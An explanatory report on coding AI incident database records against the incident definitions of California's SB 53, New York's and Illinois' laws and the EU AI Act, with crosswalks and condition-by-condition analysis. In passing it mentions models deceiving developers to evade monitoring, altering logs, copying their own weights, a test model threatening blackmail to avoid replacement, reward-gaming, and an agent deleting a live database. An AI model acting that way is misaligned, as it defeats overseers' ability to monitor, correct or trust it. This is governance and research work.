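# Coding legally reportable frontier AI incidents in public incident databases

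## What incident laws and incident databases each record

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an AI system harmed or nearly harmed someone or something. Contributors, editors or software gather news stories, court filings and similar documents, sort them by event, and describe each event in a standard form so that readers can search and compare. Incident reporting laws cover some of the same events and require companies to report them to an authority, usually within days. Most of the databases came before the laws, and their definitions differ from the legal ones. Anyone who wants to know which events in a database a developer had to report, or which reportable events are unlikely to be in any database, has to translate between the two sets of definitions.

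### How a report becomes a record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is modeled on record-keeping in aviation and computer security. *When AI Systems Fail*, the Partnership on AI post that introduced the database, points to decades of aviation safety work built on incident records, and to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives every publicly known software flaw a fixed identifier that the whole industry can cite. The AIID adopted the use of fixed identifiers and the aim of making similar incidents less likely to recur (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*).

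The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the AIID's current rulebook, uses the example of a local newspaper reporting that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance. A contributor submits the article, and an editor enters it as a *report*, meaning a piece of evidence. The editor then decides whether the report supports an *incident*, which requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

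If the event passes and no existing record covers it, the editor creates a numbered record and fills in its fields. A **field** is a slot in the record, and a **value** is one of the answers the slot allows. In this example, the alleged deployer would be the robotaxi company, the harmed or nearly harmed parties would be emergency medical services, and the implicated systems would be automated driving systems. Editors choose these values from a shared list so that two spellings of one company's name do not count as two companies. When a regulator later investigates the obstruction, the editor adds its notice to the same record as a second report, because it concerns the same event.

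The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which has human editors. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. The database thus depends on a small group of people, most of whom submit what they happen to read.

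The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost entirely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the pipeline. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups stories about the same event. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the pipeline keeps the most common label. Another model uses three articles to write the summary and fill in values such as harm type and severity. The pipeline adds articles to an event for only four days, so a story that resurfaces a month later can become a second event. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, and they expect the four-day window to have a real effect on those numbers.

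AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. The AI Incident Database's *Related Work* credits the collection to Charlie Pownall. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became an open resource independent of government and industry. Anyone can submit a case through AIAAIC's web form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and the project reviews submissions against its own criteria. The form invites cases of demonstrable harm and also controversies in which secrecy about a system fed a public backlash.

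All three databases depend on what somebody made public. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that existing databases hold only publicly reported or voluntarily submitted information, most of it high-level. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as the cause, a record must survive, that record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's scope. A US chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral passes all six easily, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may pass only the first.

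### What a reporting law does

A reporting law specifies who must report, what triggers a report, the deadline, and which authority receives it. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models that require the most computation. They must report any "critical safety incident", which the statute defines as any of four kinds of event. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a developer has 15 days to report to the California Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the event poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law also use the term "critical safety incident".

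The EU AI Act has a different trigger, the "serious incident", which it defines by four kinds of harm. The deadline for reporting incidents involving high-risk AI systems is 15 days by default, 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports go to national authorities, while providers of the largest general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office.

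Most of the mismatch between the two kinds of definition comes from their different purposes. A legal definition determines who must act, and a company that misreads it may break the law. Drafters therefore have reason to keep it narrow and to tie it to facts that a company can establish about its own models. A database definition is used to select events worth learning from, and an editor can easily correct a mistake. The AIID can therefore record allegations, and Atherton and McGregor warn that an incident title is not a finding of legal liability or technical causation. Sidhu and colleagues argue that databases can host several classification schemes without trouble because each is used to answer different questions, whereas conflicting legal definitions cause friction because each one creates obligations.

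Reportable events are often the most severe of those the databases record, but some may fall outside the databases entirely. The AIID's guide offers as a model record a bankruptcy motion that a law firm filed with AI-generated errors, which is nowhere near California's threshold. Mengesha and colleagues object that even the EU's broader definition leaves out many harms that common sense would call serious. However, one of California's four alternatives covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Such an event could take place entirely inside a company, and the AIID by default leaves out failures that stay inside testing and have no further consequence.

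### Whether unrealised harm counts

Wei and Heim (2025) write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their working definition covers both events that caused harm and **near misses**, which could have caused harm but did not. The three databases treat near misses differently.

The AIID defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated. Near harm is narrower than near miss. Atherton and McGregor require a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system that stopped it. An event meets that test if a bank employee interrupts a customer about to send money to a voice-cloning scammer, but usually not if a safeguard inside the system worked as designed. The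 AIID puts risks that have not yet turned into an event in a separate class called *issues*. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that the AIID's editors created this class after a backlog of submissions that failed the incident test had built up in the review queue.

The OECD defines an **AI incident** as an event or circumstance in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harms it lists are damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An **AI hazard** is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of those harms. Near misses are therefore hazards, regardless of how the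 harm was averted.

AIAAIC has a single category. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition, which covers sudden, publicly known events that amount to a crisis, emergency, loss or disruption. The definition does not require actual harm, only that the event "potentially causes harm".

The cases below use a factory robot to illustrate the differences. The AIID's guide specifies how to classify the two middle cases in its own database. Most of the other entries are interpretations of the definitions, and some could be decided either way.

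| Event | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot strikes a worker | Incident | Incident | Incident, once public |
| The robot swings dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Incident, once public |
| The robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Usually not an incident | Probably a hazard | Unclear: is a stopped robot a "disruption"? |
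| Researchers publish an attack on this type of robot that nobody has used | Issue | Hazard, if the flaw counts as a "circumstance" | Probably not an incident |

These choices change the totals considerably. Hazards make up more than a third of AIM's entries, so including them raises the count by more than half. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues failures by AI agents (systems that act through software tools) and marks each record by whether a real party suffered a real consequence. A coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database counts as realised harm. A crafted email that could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data counts as demonstrated only, because no source documented harm to a customer. Of the registry's 487 records, 184 involve realised harm, so its count also depends heavily on whether the other records are included.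 Among the 285 records that came from security disclosures and research demonstrations, 5 involve realised harm.

Sidhu and colleagues read the EU definition as based mainly on realised harm, while California's covers both realised harm and the deception case, where increased risk is enough. A coder (the person or language model that fills in the fields) therefore cannot apply the same rule about near misses to both laws.

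### Clauses, conditions and crosswalks

A school might require staff to phone a parent the same day if (a) a pupil gets hurt on school grounds and needs a doctor, or (b) a pupil leaves the grounds without permission. Here (a) and (b) are **clauses**, and meeting either one is enough. Each clause is made up of **conditions**, which are single facts that someone can check, and all of them must hold for the clause to be met. Clause (a) has three conditions (the pupil is hurt, it happens on school grounds, and the injury needs a doctor), and clause (b) has two (the pupil leaves the grounds and does not have permission).

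The school nurse already keeps a log with fields for the injury, the place and the action taken. A **crosswalk** is a table that lists each condition of the rule, the field that records it, and how closely the two match.

| Condition | Field in the nurse's log | Match |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The pupil got hurt | Injury | Exact |
| (a) It happened on school grounds | Place | Exact |
| (a) The pupil needed a doctor | Action taken | Partial: "sent home" covers a headache and a broken wrist alike |
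| (b) The pupil left the grounds | None | No match |
| (b) The pupil had no permission | None | No match |

Suppose a pupil falls in the playground and the nurse writes "sprain, playground, sent home". Two conditions of clause (a) hold and the third is unknown, so the log cannot show whether the school had to phone. The same logic applies to the statutes. A clause holds only if all its conditions hold, fails if any condition fails, and otherwise stays open. An event falls outside the definition only if every clause fails. An empty field must not be treated as a "no". The log has no fields for clause (b) because the nurse keeps it to treat children and reorder bandages, not to track truancy.

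Crosswalks already exist in AI incident work, though for technical categories. Kumar and colleagues mapped their registry to a published list of ten security risks for AI agents. They gave at least one code to each of the 451 records within the list's scope and marked the other 36 as out of scope instead of leaving them blank. This practice is worth copying because it lets readers distinguish records the list doesn't cover from records nobody checked.

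### Who would use one, and the order of work

Database editors would use a legal crosswalk to see which fields are missing and which existing records to review. A regulator could use it to search public records for events that may have met a reporting trigger, then compare them with the reports it received. A match would justify only a question to the company, because much of a public record is allegation. Standards bodies also have an interest. NIST, the US standards agency, lists SB 53 and the EU AI Act among the frameworks under analysis in workshop slides on a planned international standard for the data in AI incident reports.

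Researchers who count incidents may gain the most, because each team sets its own rules. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, pooled 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC, combined actual and potential harm in one corpus, and kept duplicates across databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) used the same three databases but merged records of the same event. Among AIM events missing from the other two databases, it kept only those in which harm occurred. Each approach suits its study's research question, but neither produces a count of events that a developer may have had to report.

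Producing such a count takes seven steps:

1. Split California's definition into conditions that a coder can answer with yes, no or unknown.
2. Do the same for the EU definition.
3. Match the conditions about harm to fields that the databases already have, and grade each match.
4. Identify the conditions that have no field, chiefly those on loss of control, deception and access to model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).
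5. Code two incidents from 2026 against both laws, to see where the table breaks.
6. Write new fields for the gaps and test whether different coders fill them in the same way.
7. Work out what confidential reporting keeps from public view, and update the table when legislatures change the definitions.

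## The California definition, condition by condition

Section 22757.11(d) of California's Business and Professions Code, added by the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a critical safety incident in four clauses totaling fewer than 90 words. Some terms in those clauses are defined separately, and the definition of "catastrophic risk" is longer than the four clauses combined. A coder who works from the clauses alone will miss most of the conditions.

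### The four clauses as formulas

| Clause | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | frontier model AND unauthorised (access to OR modification of OR exfiltration of) its weights AND causation AND (death OR bodily injury) |
| 2 | harm AND causation AND a catastrophic risk that materialised |
| 3 | frontier model AND loss of control AND causation AND (death OR bodily injury) |
| 4 | frontier model AND deceptive techniques AND aimed at the developer AND subverting its (controls OR monitoring) AND NOT inside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour AND materially increased catastrophic risk shown |

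Every clause requires a frontier model. Clauses 1, 3 and 4 mention one directly, and clause 2 includes one through the definition of catastrophic risk. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model can pass the threshold after its first release.

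The past tense in that definition ("was trained") leaves a small gap. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but the half-trained model has not yet passed that figure. If the model deceives its developer at that stage, the event arguably falls outside clause 4. Developers do not always publish compute figures for finished models, and when they don't, the answer is "unknown".

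Theft of model weights meets clause 1 only if it results in death or bodily injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even without harm. The clause does not specify who must access or copy the weights, so an outside hacker, an employee and a model that copies its own weights could all qualify. "Unauthorized" appears only before "access", but a coder should also apply it to modification, because otherwise every routine fine-tuning run would satisfy that part of the clause.

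Clauses 1 and 3 set no minimum for bodily injury, so one person's broken finger is enough. Only "serious injury" counts toward the threshold for a catastrophic risk, and the 24-hour reporting deadline depends on a risk of "death or serious physical injury". The Act defines none of these terms. A coder should therefore record what the injuries were and how many people were hurt before deciding which term applies.

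The causal wording varies too. Clauses 1 and 2 require harm that results from the event, and clause 3 requires loss of control "causing" harm. A catastrophic risk requires only that the developer's activity would "materially contribute" to harm. The wording of the three clauses is close to the causal test that editors of the AI Incident Database already apply. Material contribution seems looser, because a model could contribute materially to an attack that skilled people might have managed without it.

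Clause 4 does not require harm, but the deception must target the developer and subvert controls or monitoring. This excludes a chatbot that lies to customers. It also excludes a model that exaggerates its progress in a status report, unless the exaggeration hides something that the developer's monitoring is meant to catch.

Because the evaluation condition refers to "this behavior", it excludes an event only if the test was designed to elicit deception. Arnold and Llerena apply this reading to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which happened during a test of hacking skill.

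The final condition of clause 4 is probably the hardest to code, because "increased" needs a baseline and the Act doesn't give one. Arnold and Llerena point out that most capability improvements raise the potential consequences of a model's actions, so being capable cannot be enough by itself for a model to meet the condition. One workable baseline is the developer's latest published risk assessment, which large developers have to summarise when they release a model. If the assessment concluded that the model could not evade monitoring and the model then did so, the event shows an increase. If the assessment had already described the behaviour and accounted for it, the event probably doesn't show an increase. This test is a coding convention, and a court could choose another.

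### What makes a risk catastrophic

Clauses 2 and 4 both depend on this nested definition:

```
catastrophic risk =
    foreseeable AND material
    AND developer's activity would contribute materially
    AND (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured
         OR more than $1 billion in property damage or loss)
    AND single incident
    AND (weapon assistance OR unsupervised attack or crime
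         OR evasion of control)
    AND NOT (publicly available information
             OR lawful federal activity
             OR no material contribution by the model)
```

The casualty threshold starts at 51 people. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so an incident with 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries meets it. Casualties cannot be combined with financial damage to reach a threshold. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at more than 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

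All of the harm must arise from one incident, but the Act does not define "incident". If a model gives the same lethal advice to 60 people in separate conversations, a coder could count one incident or 60. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm from one model across many people or deployments as an open problem.

For the financial condition, property can be "tangible or intangible", so stolen data and cryptocurrency count as well as wrecked machinery. Under section 22757.16, a fall in the value of equity does not count. If an attack causes $200 million in damage to a company's systems and lowers its market value by $5 billion, the figure to code is $200 million. News reports often give a single loss figure that mixes repair costs, lost sales and share prices, so a coder needs the breakdown. It is unclear from the text whether lost sales are a "loss of property".

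The model must also do one of three things: (1) give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) act with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or (3) evade the control of its developer or user. Only the second requires the absence of human oversight. A cyberattack in which a criminal gang directs the model step by step therefore counts only if it meets the first or third condition, however much damage it does.

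Three exclusions narrow the definition further:

- Information from the model does not count if people could get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion covers what a model tells people. It does not cover what a model does.
- Lawful activity of the federal government does not count. State and foreign governments get no such exemption.
- Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model made no material contribution. This mostly repeats a condition that the main definition already contains, and one answer can usually serve for both.

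Whether a risk was "foreseeable" can decide a case. If a model's weapon advice led to 200 deaths by a route that no one could have anticipated, a developer could argue that there was no catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, so none could have materialised. Clause 3 would cover the event only if it also involved loss of control. A coder should look for warnings that predate the event, such as the developer's own risk assessments, and avoid treating the disaster itself as proof that it was foreseeable.

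### Two readings of clause 2

Clause 2 covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". On the narrow reading, the harm itself must exceed the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. On the broad reading, any harm is enough if it came from a risk that could have caused harm on that scale.

Suppose an agent built on a frontier model, running without supervision, steals $40 million from bank accounts before the bank blocks it. Clauses 1 and 3 are not met because nobody is injured, and clause 4 is not met because the agent hides nothing from its developer. On the narrow reading, clause 2 is not met either, because $40 million is far below $1 billion. On the broad reading, clause 2 is met if the same agent could foreseeably have stolen more than $1 billion in one go, so the developer's duty to report depends on which reading is right.

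The narrow reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "materialization". A risk that a building will collapse materializes when the building collapses, not when a piece of plaster falls. Arnold and Llerena read the clause this way. They describe three of the four categories as requiring actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the catastrophic thresholds.

The broad reading also has textual support. The thresholds are part of the definition of a risk, while clause 2 requires only "harm". If the 51 deaths are the materialisation, the words "harm resulting from" add nothing. The Act also instructs courts to construe it liberally in light of its purposes, and its findings describe reporting as a way to tell the government about "ongoing and emerging risks". Requiring reports only after 51 deaths does little for that purpose, since the authorities would hear of such an event anyway. Arnold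 and Llerena make the same point, but as a criticism of the law rather than an argument for the broad reading.

The drafting history offers support for both readings. The final analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists a late amendment that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". But it also gives, as an example of a critical incident, a developer's discovery that its model helped develop a bioweapon. This example fails the narrow reading because an unused weapon has killed nobody. It fits even the broad reading poorly, unless the weapon's existence counts as harm. Committee staff may have thought the definition was broader than its wording.

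The narrow reading looks slightly stronger, and a developer deciding whether it must report has good reason to prefer it. But the argument is close, so a database should not build either reading into its records. The coder can record separately whether any harm resulted and whether the harm passed a threshold. The broad reading uses the first answer, together with a judgement about how large the harm could have become, and the narrow reading uses the second. Users can then count incidents under either reading, and nobody has to recode them if an official finding settles which reading is correct.

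### Terms without a definition

"Harm" and "incident" are not the only words that a coder has to interpret unaided.

| Term | Where it matters | Question the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Clause 3 | Must someone try to stop the model and fail, or is it enough that nobody was directing it? |
| Deceptive techniques | Clause 4 | Must the model conceal something, or is breaking a restriction enough? |
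| Bodily injury | Clauses 1 and 3 | Does psychiatric harm count if there is no physical injury? |
| Expert-level assistance | Catastrophic risk | Which expert is the standard, and how much help is enough? |
| Meaningful human oversight | Catastrophic risk | Does a person who approves every action without reading it provide oversight? |
| Cyberattack | Catastrophic risk | Does probing a network count, or only breaking in? |
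| Internal use | Reporting form | Does testing by an outside evaluator count? |

"Loss of control" is the most important term in clause 3, which contains little else. The committee's analysis, summarising an international safety report, describes it as models operating harmfully "without the direct control of a human overseer". That description is broad, and the examples that follow it are mixed. In one, a program learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles to collect points. It pursued the wrong goal, but nothing in the example suggests that its designers couldn't switch it off. In another, a model in a test learned that an engineer was about to replace it and indicated that it would blackmail him, which is much closer to resisting human control.

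The Act's third kind of catastrophic conduct is "evading the control" of a developer or user, while clause 3 refers to "loss of control". If the drafters chose different words to mean different things, loss of control can result from a malfunction, with no evasion by the model. Clause 3 would then cover an agent that keeps running after a stop command because of a software bug. It need not cover every harmful action that an unsupervised model takes, since a user who deliberately leaves an agent alone may still be able to stop it at any time.

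The Act's wording elsewhere also helps in interpreting "deceptive techniques". It requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". That phrase covers getting around oversight by any means, and the drafters did not use it in clause 4. Arnold and Llerena note that deception is especially hard to define if it depends on an agent's intentions. A system that breaks through a restriction may simply be using every available means to finish its task. A coder can leave intentions aside and look for a false or missing signal: an altered log, a misleading explanation, or different behaviour when the model detects a monitor. An open breach with an accurate log would then not meet the condition. If the public reports do not reveal whether the model hid anything, the answer is "unknown".

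### The second definition in the same Act

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The second definition is in section 1107 of the Labor Code, part of a chapter that protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Most of its wording is identical to the first, but two differences change how incidents are coded.

The Labor Code version replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model" throughout, including in its own definition of catastrophic risk. This removes the minimum of 10^26 operations, although the employer must still be a frontier developer. In addition to death and bodily injury, Clause 1 covers damage to or loss of property, with no minimum amount.

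Suppose someone steals the weights of a small, older model from a frontier developer and uses them to defraud a shop of $3,000. This incident meets clause 1 of the Labor Code version but fails clause 1 of the Business and Professions Code version for two reasons, because the model is too small and nobody was hurt. The Business and Professions Code chapter defines property to include intangible property, but the Labor Code chapter doesn't repeat that definition, so it is less clear there whether copied weights are in themselves a loss of property.

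The wider version identifies the "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It creates no duty to report to the state. The wider wording may be left over from an earlier draft, since the committee lists the removal of foundation models below the compute threshold among the late changes.

Lawyers' summaries can mix the two definitions. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the Labor Code phrase "loss of control of a foundation model" while describing the reports that developers send to the state. It also shortens clause 2 to harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, which drops "materialization", the word the narrow reading depends on. A coder who worked from that summary would include events that developers don't have to report. Each coded answer should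 therefore cite the section it applies, such as "22757.11(d)(1)" or "Labor Code 1107(c)(1)", and the date of the text. The date matters because California may add to its rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a September order for further safety rules.

### Who reports, when, and on what form

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". Under the Act, only a large frontier developer, which together with its affiliates earns more than $500 million a year, faces a civil penalty for failing to report. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

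The 15-day deadline for reporting to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. According to the committee's analysis, a developer that sends the 24-hour alert for an imminent risk must still file the 15-day report. Developers may amend a report when they learn more. The Act encourages but does not require them to report incidents involving foundation models below the compute threshold.

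Members of the public may report as well. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal that accepts confidential reports from both groups. The portal also accepts the periodic summaries in which large developers assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

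The incident form has to contain four items:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short, plain description;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Item 2 requires the reporter to match facts to the definition, as an outside coder does. The Act does not list the model's name, the number of people harmed or the clause involved as separate items, although a developer may have to mention them to give its reasons. Clause 4 covers deceptive behaviour by a model, which can go on for weeks before anyone notices, so a database should record the date of the behaviour separately from the date of discovery.

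Item 4 matters because the definition does not limit critical safety incidents to released models. The Act's definition of "deploy" covers letting outsiders use, change or copy a model, or build it into other software, but excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer's own engineers working with an unreleased model are clearly using it internally. An outside laboratory's testing of that model is not deployment, but "internal" does not describe it well either. The safest course is to record who was using the model and for what, and to derive the answer to item 4 from that.

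### New York and Illinois

New York's Governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That version used different thresholds, including death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The Governor signed amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as aligning the law with California's. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's four clauses, the nested definition of catastrophic risk and the equity rule. Coders should avoid commentary written before the amendments.

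Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same four clauses as California's definition. It uses one definition for both incident reports and whistleblower protection, so it avoids California's problem of having two versions.

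The definitions match, but the duties around them differ.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, plus the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that one occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | learns facts that support a reasonable belief |
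| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. A developer that is still investigating could argue that it has not yet "discovered" an incident in California's sense. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if the developer has reached no conclusion. For the same event, the New York deadline could pass before the California period has started. A database that tracks whether reports were on time needs the date the developer learned the main facts, which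 public sources will often lack.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the law takes effect. The section on incident reports contains no such delay, so the duty to report incidents begins when the law takes effect. The text is also slightly inconsistent about what a report must contain. The state's reporting mechanism must include the same four items as California's, but the sentence listing what a developer must disclose omits one of them, internal use.

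New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in that state, and it exempts academic research by accredited colleges there. It lets the new office write rules and consider more reporting requirements, so the state's form may grow beyond four items. All three laws allow a developer to meet the duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated. Only New York's law expressly requires a copy of the federal report.

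For an event in 2026, only California's law can create a duty to report. From January 2027, coders can use one set of answers on the four clauses for all three states, as long as the record also includes the relevant dates and any connection to New York. New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. These lists will give coders an official source for identifying large frontier developers, but they will name companies rather than models, so coders cannot use them to prove that a particular model passed 10^26 operations.

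## The EU definition, condition by condition

Three of California's four clauses specify how things went wrong: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, or deception of the developer. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act doesn't specify a mechanism. An AI system has to go wrong somehow, and one of a short list of harms has to follow. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reproduces the definition, which reduces to this:

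```
serious incident =
    (incident OR malfunction) of an AI system
    AND direct or indirect causal link to the harm
    AND ( (a) death OR serious harm to a person's health
       OR (b) serious AND irreversible disruption
              of critical infrastructure
       OR (c) breach of EU-law obligations meant
              to protect fundamental rights
       OR (d) serious harm to the environment OR to property )
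```

The definition doesn't depend on the size of the model or the purpose of the system. If a spam filter deletes an urgent message to a doctor and a patient dies as a result, the event fits the definition. The filter's maker probably doesn't have to report it, though, because the duty to report comes from two other articles, each of which binds only certain companies. A coder therefore needs to determine separately whether each event was a serious incident and whether anyone had to report it.

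### What went wrong, and whether it caused the harm

The Act does not define "incident". In its draft guidance, the European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance that the provider stated in its technical documentation. The Commission's examples are misclassifications, big drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. It advises against distinguishing strictly between the two terms, so a coder can cover both by asking whether the system behaved in a way its provider did not intend.

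Misuse is harder to classify because a model that follows a user's instructions may still have malfunctioned. Under the draft, the stated performance covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the intended purpose. If a criminal asks a model for working malware and the model writes it, that is a malfunction if the provider's documentation stated that the model refuses such requests. A coder can look for such a statement in the developer's publications, and should answer "unknown" if they don't find one.

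An incident counts as the cause of a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in the form it did without the incident. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) calls this the "but for" test.

The word "indirectly" extends the definition to harm that occurs through someone else's decision. In the Commission's first example, a system analyses a medical image wrongly, a physician relies on the analysis, and the patient is harmed. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain. The draft excludes harm from users' unexpected errors. Harm therefore counts as indirect when a physician relies on a wrong analysis, but probably not when the physician misreads a correct one. News reports often leave out which of these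 happened.

A provider must report once a causal link is reasonably likely, even without proof, but the harm itself must have occurred. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes a serious incident as one where a system "causes or may cause" the listed harms. A coder who followed that summary would include near misses, which the definition excludes.

### How serious, and how permanent

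The European Commission draws on its medical device guidance to define serious harm to health. Such harm can include a life-threatening injury, a stay in hospital, and temporary impairment of a part of the body or its function. A broken finger plausibly qualifies and a bruise does not, so the threshold is only a little higher than California's "bodily injury". The list also includes psychological disease that prevents someone from carrying on significant life activities, whereas SB 53 leaves open whether psychological harm counts.

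Disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, and the second condition removes most of the events that make headlines. The draft treats a disruption as serious if, for example, it threatens lives or disrupts social and economic activity. Signs that it is irreversible include:

- physical infrastructure needs rebuilding, or the event destroyed specialised equipment that is not readily available;
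- essential records, such as patient data, are lost and nobody can reconstruct them;
- a critical node, such as a power substation, will take years to repair or replace;
- water, soil or air is contaminated.

If an AI system blacks out a city for two days and the power then comes back, the disruption is serious but does not meet the irreversibility condition. If an agent wipes a hospital's records, reversibility depends on whether a working backup existed. DLA Piper lists signs of irreversibility as ways to decide whether a disruption is serious, but a coder has to assess the two conditions separately. Providers have two days to report this kind of harm, which is often too little time to know whether it is permanent. The Commission says to file an initial report anyway, so some reports will concern disruptions that turn out to be reversible.

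The rights clause is the only one of the four without the word "serious". Read literally, it covers any breach of any EU obligation that protects fundamental rights, including a single unlawful disclosure of someone's personal data. The Commission reads it much more narrowly and would require reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with rights under the EU Charter "on a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes residents of certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of certain ethnic backgrounds. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) repeats the large-scale condition without questioning it.

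The Commission's reason is that without a filter, authorities would receive reports that call for no action. But a court could easily take the other view, because the legislators wrote "serious" into the other three clauses and left it out of this one, whereas the OECD's parallel definition of a serious AI incident requires a serious violation or breach. The draft is not entirely consistent either, since one of its examples of indirect causation is a single person who is refused a loan, though that example may be meant only to illustrate causation.

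A database can avoid choosing between the readings by recording how many people the breach affected and which EU law is at issue. It should also record who says there was a breach. Whether a company infringed an obligation is a legal conclusion, and for most public incidents no court or regulator will have reached one.

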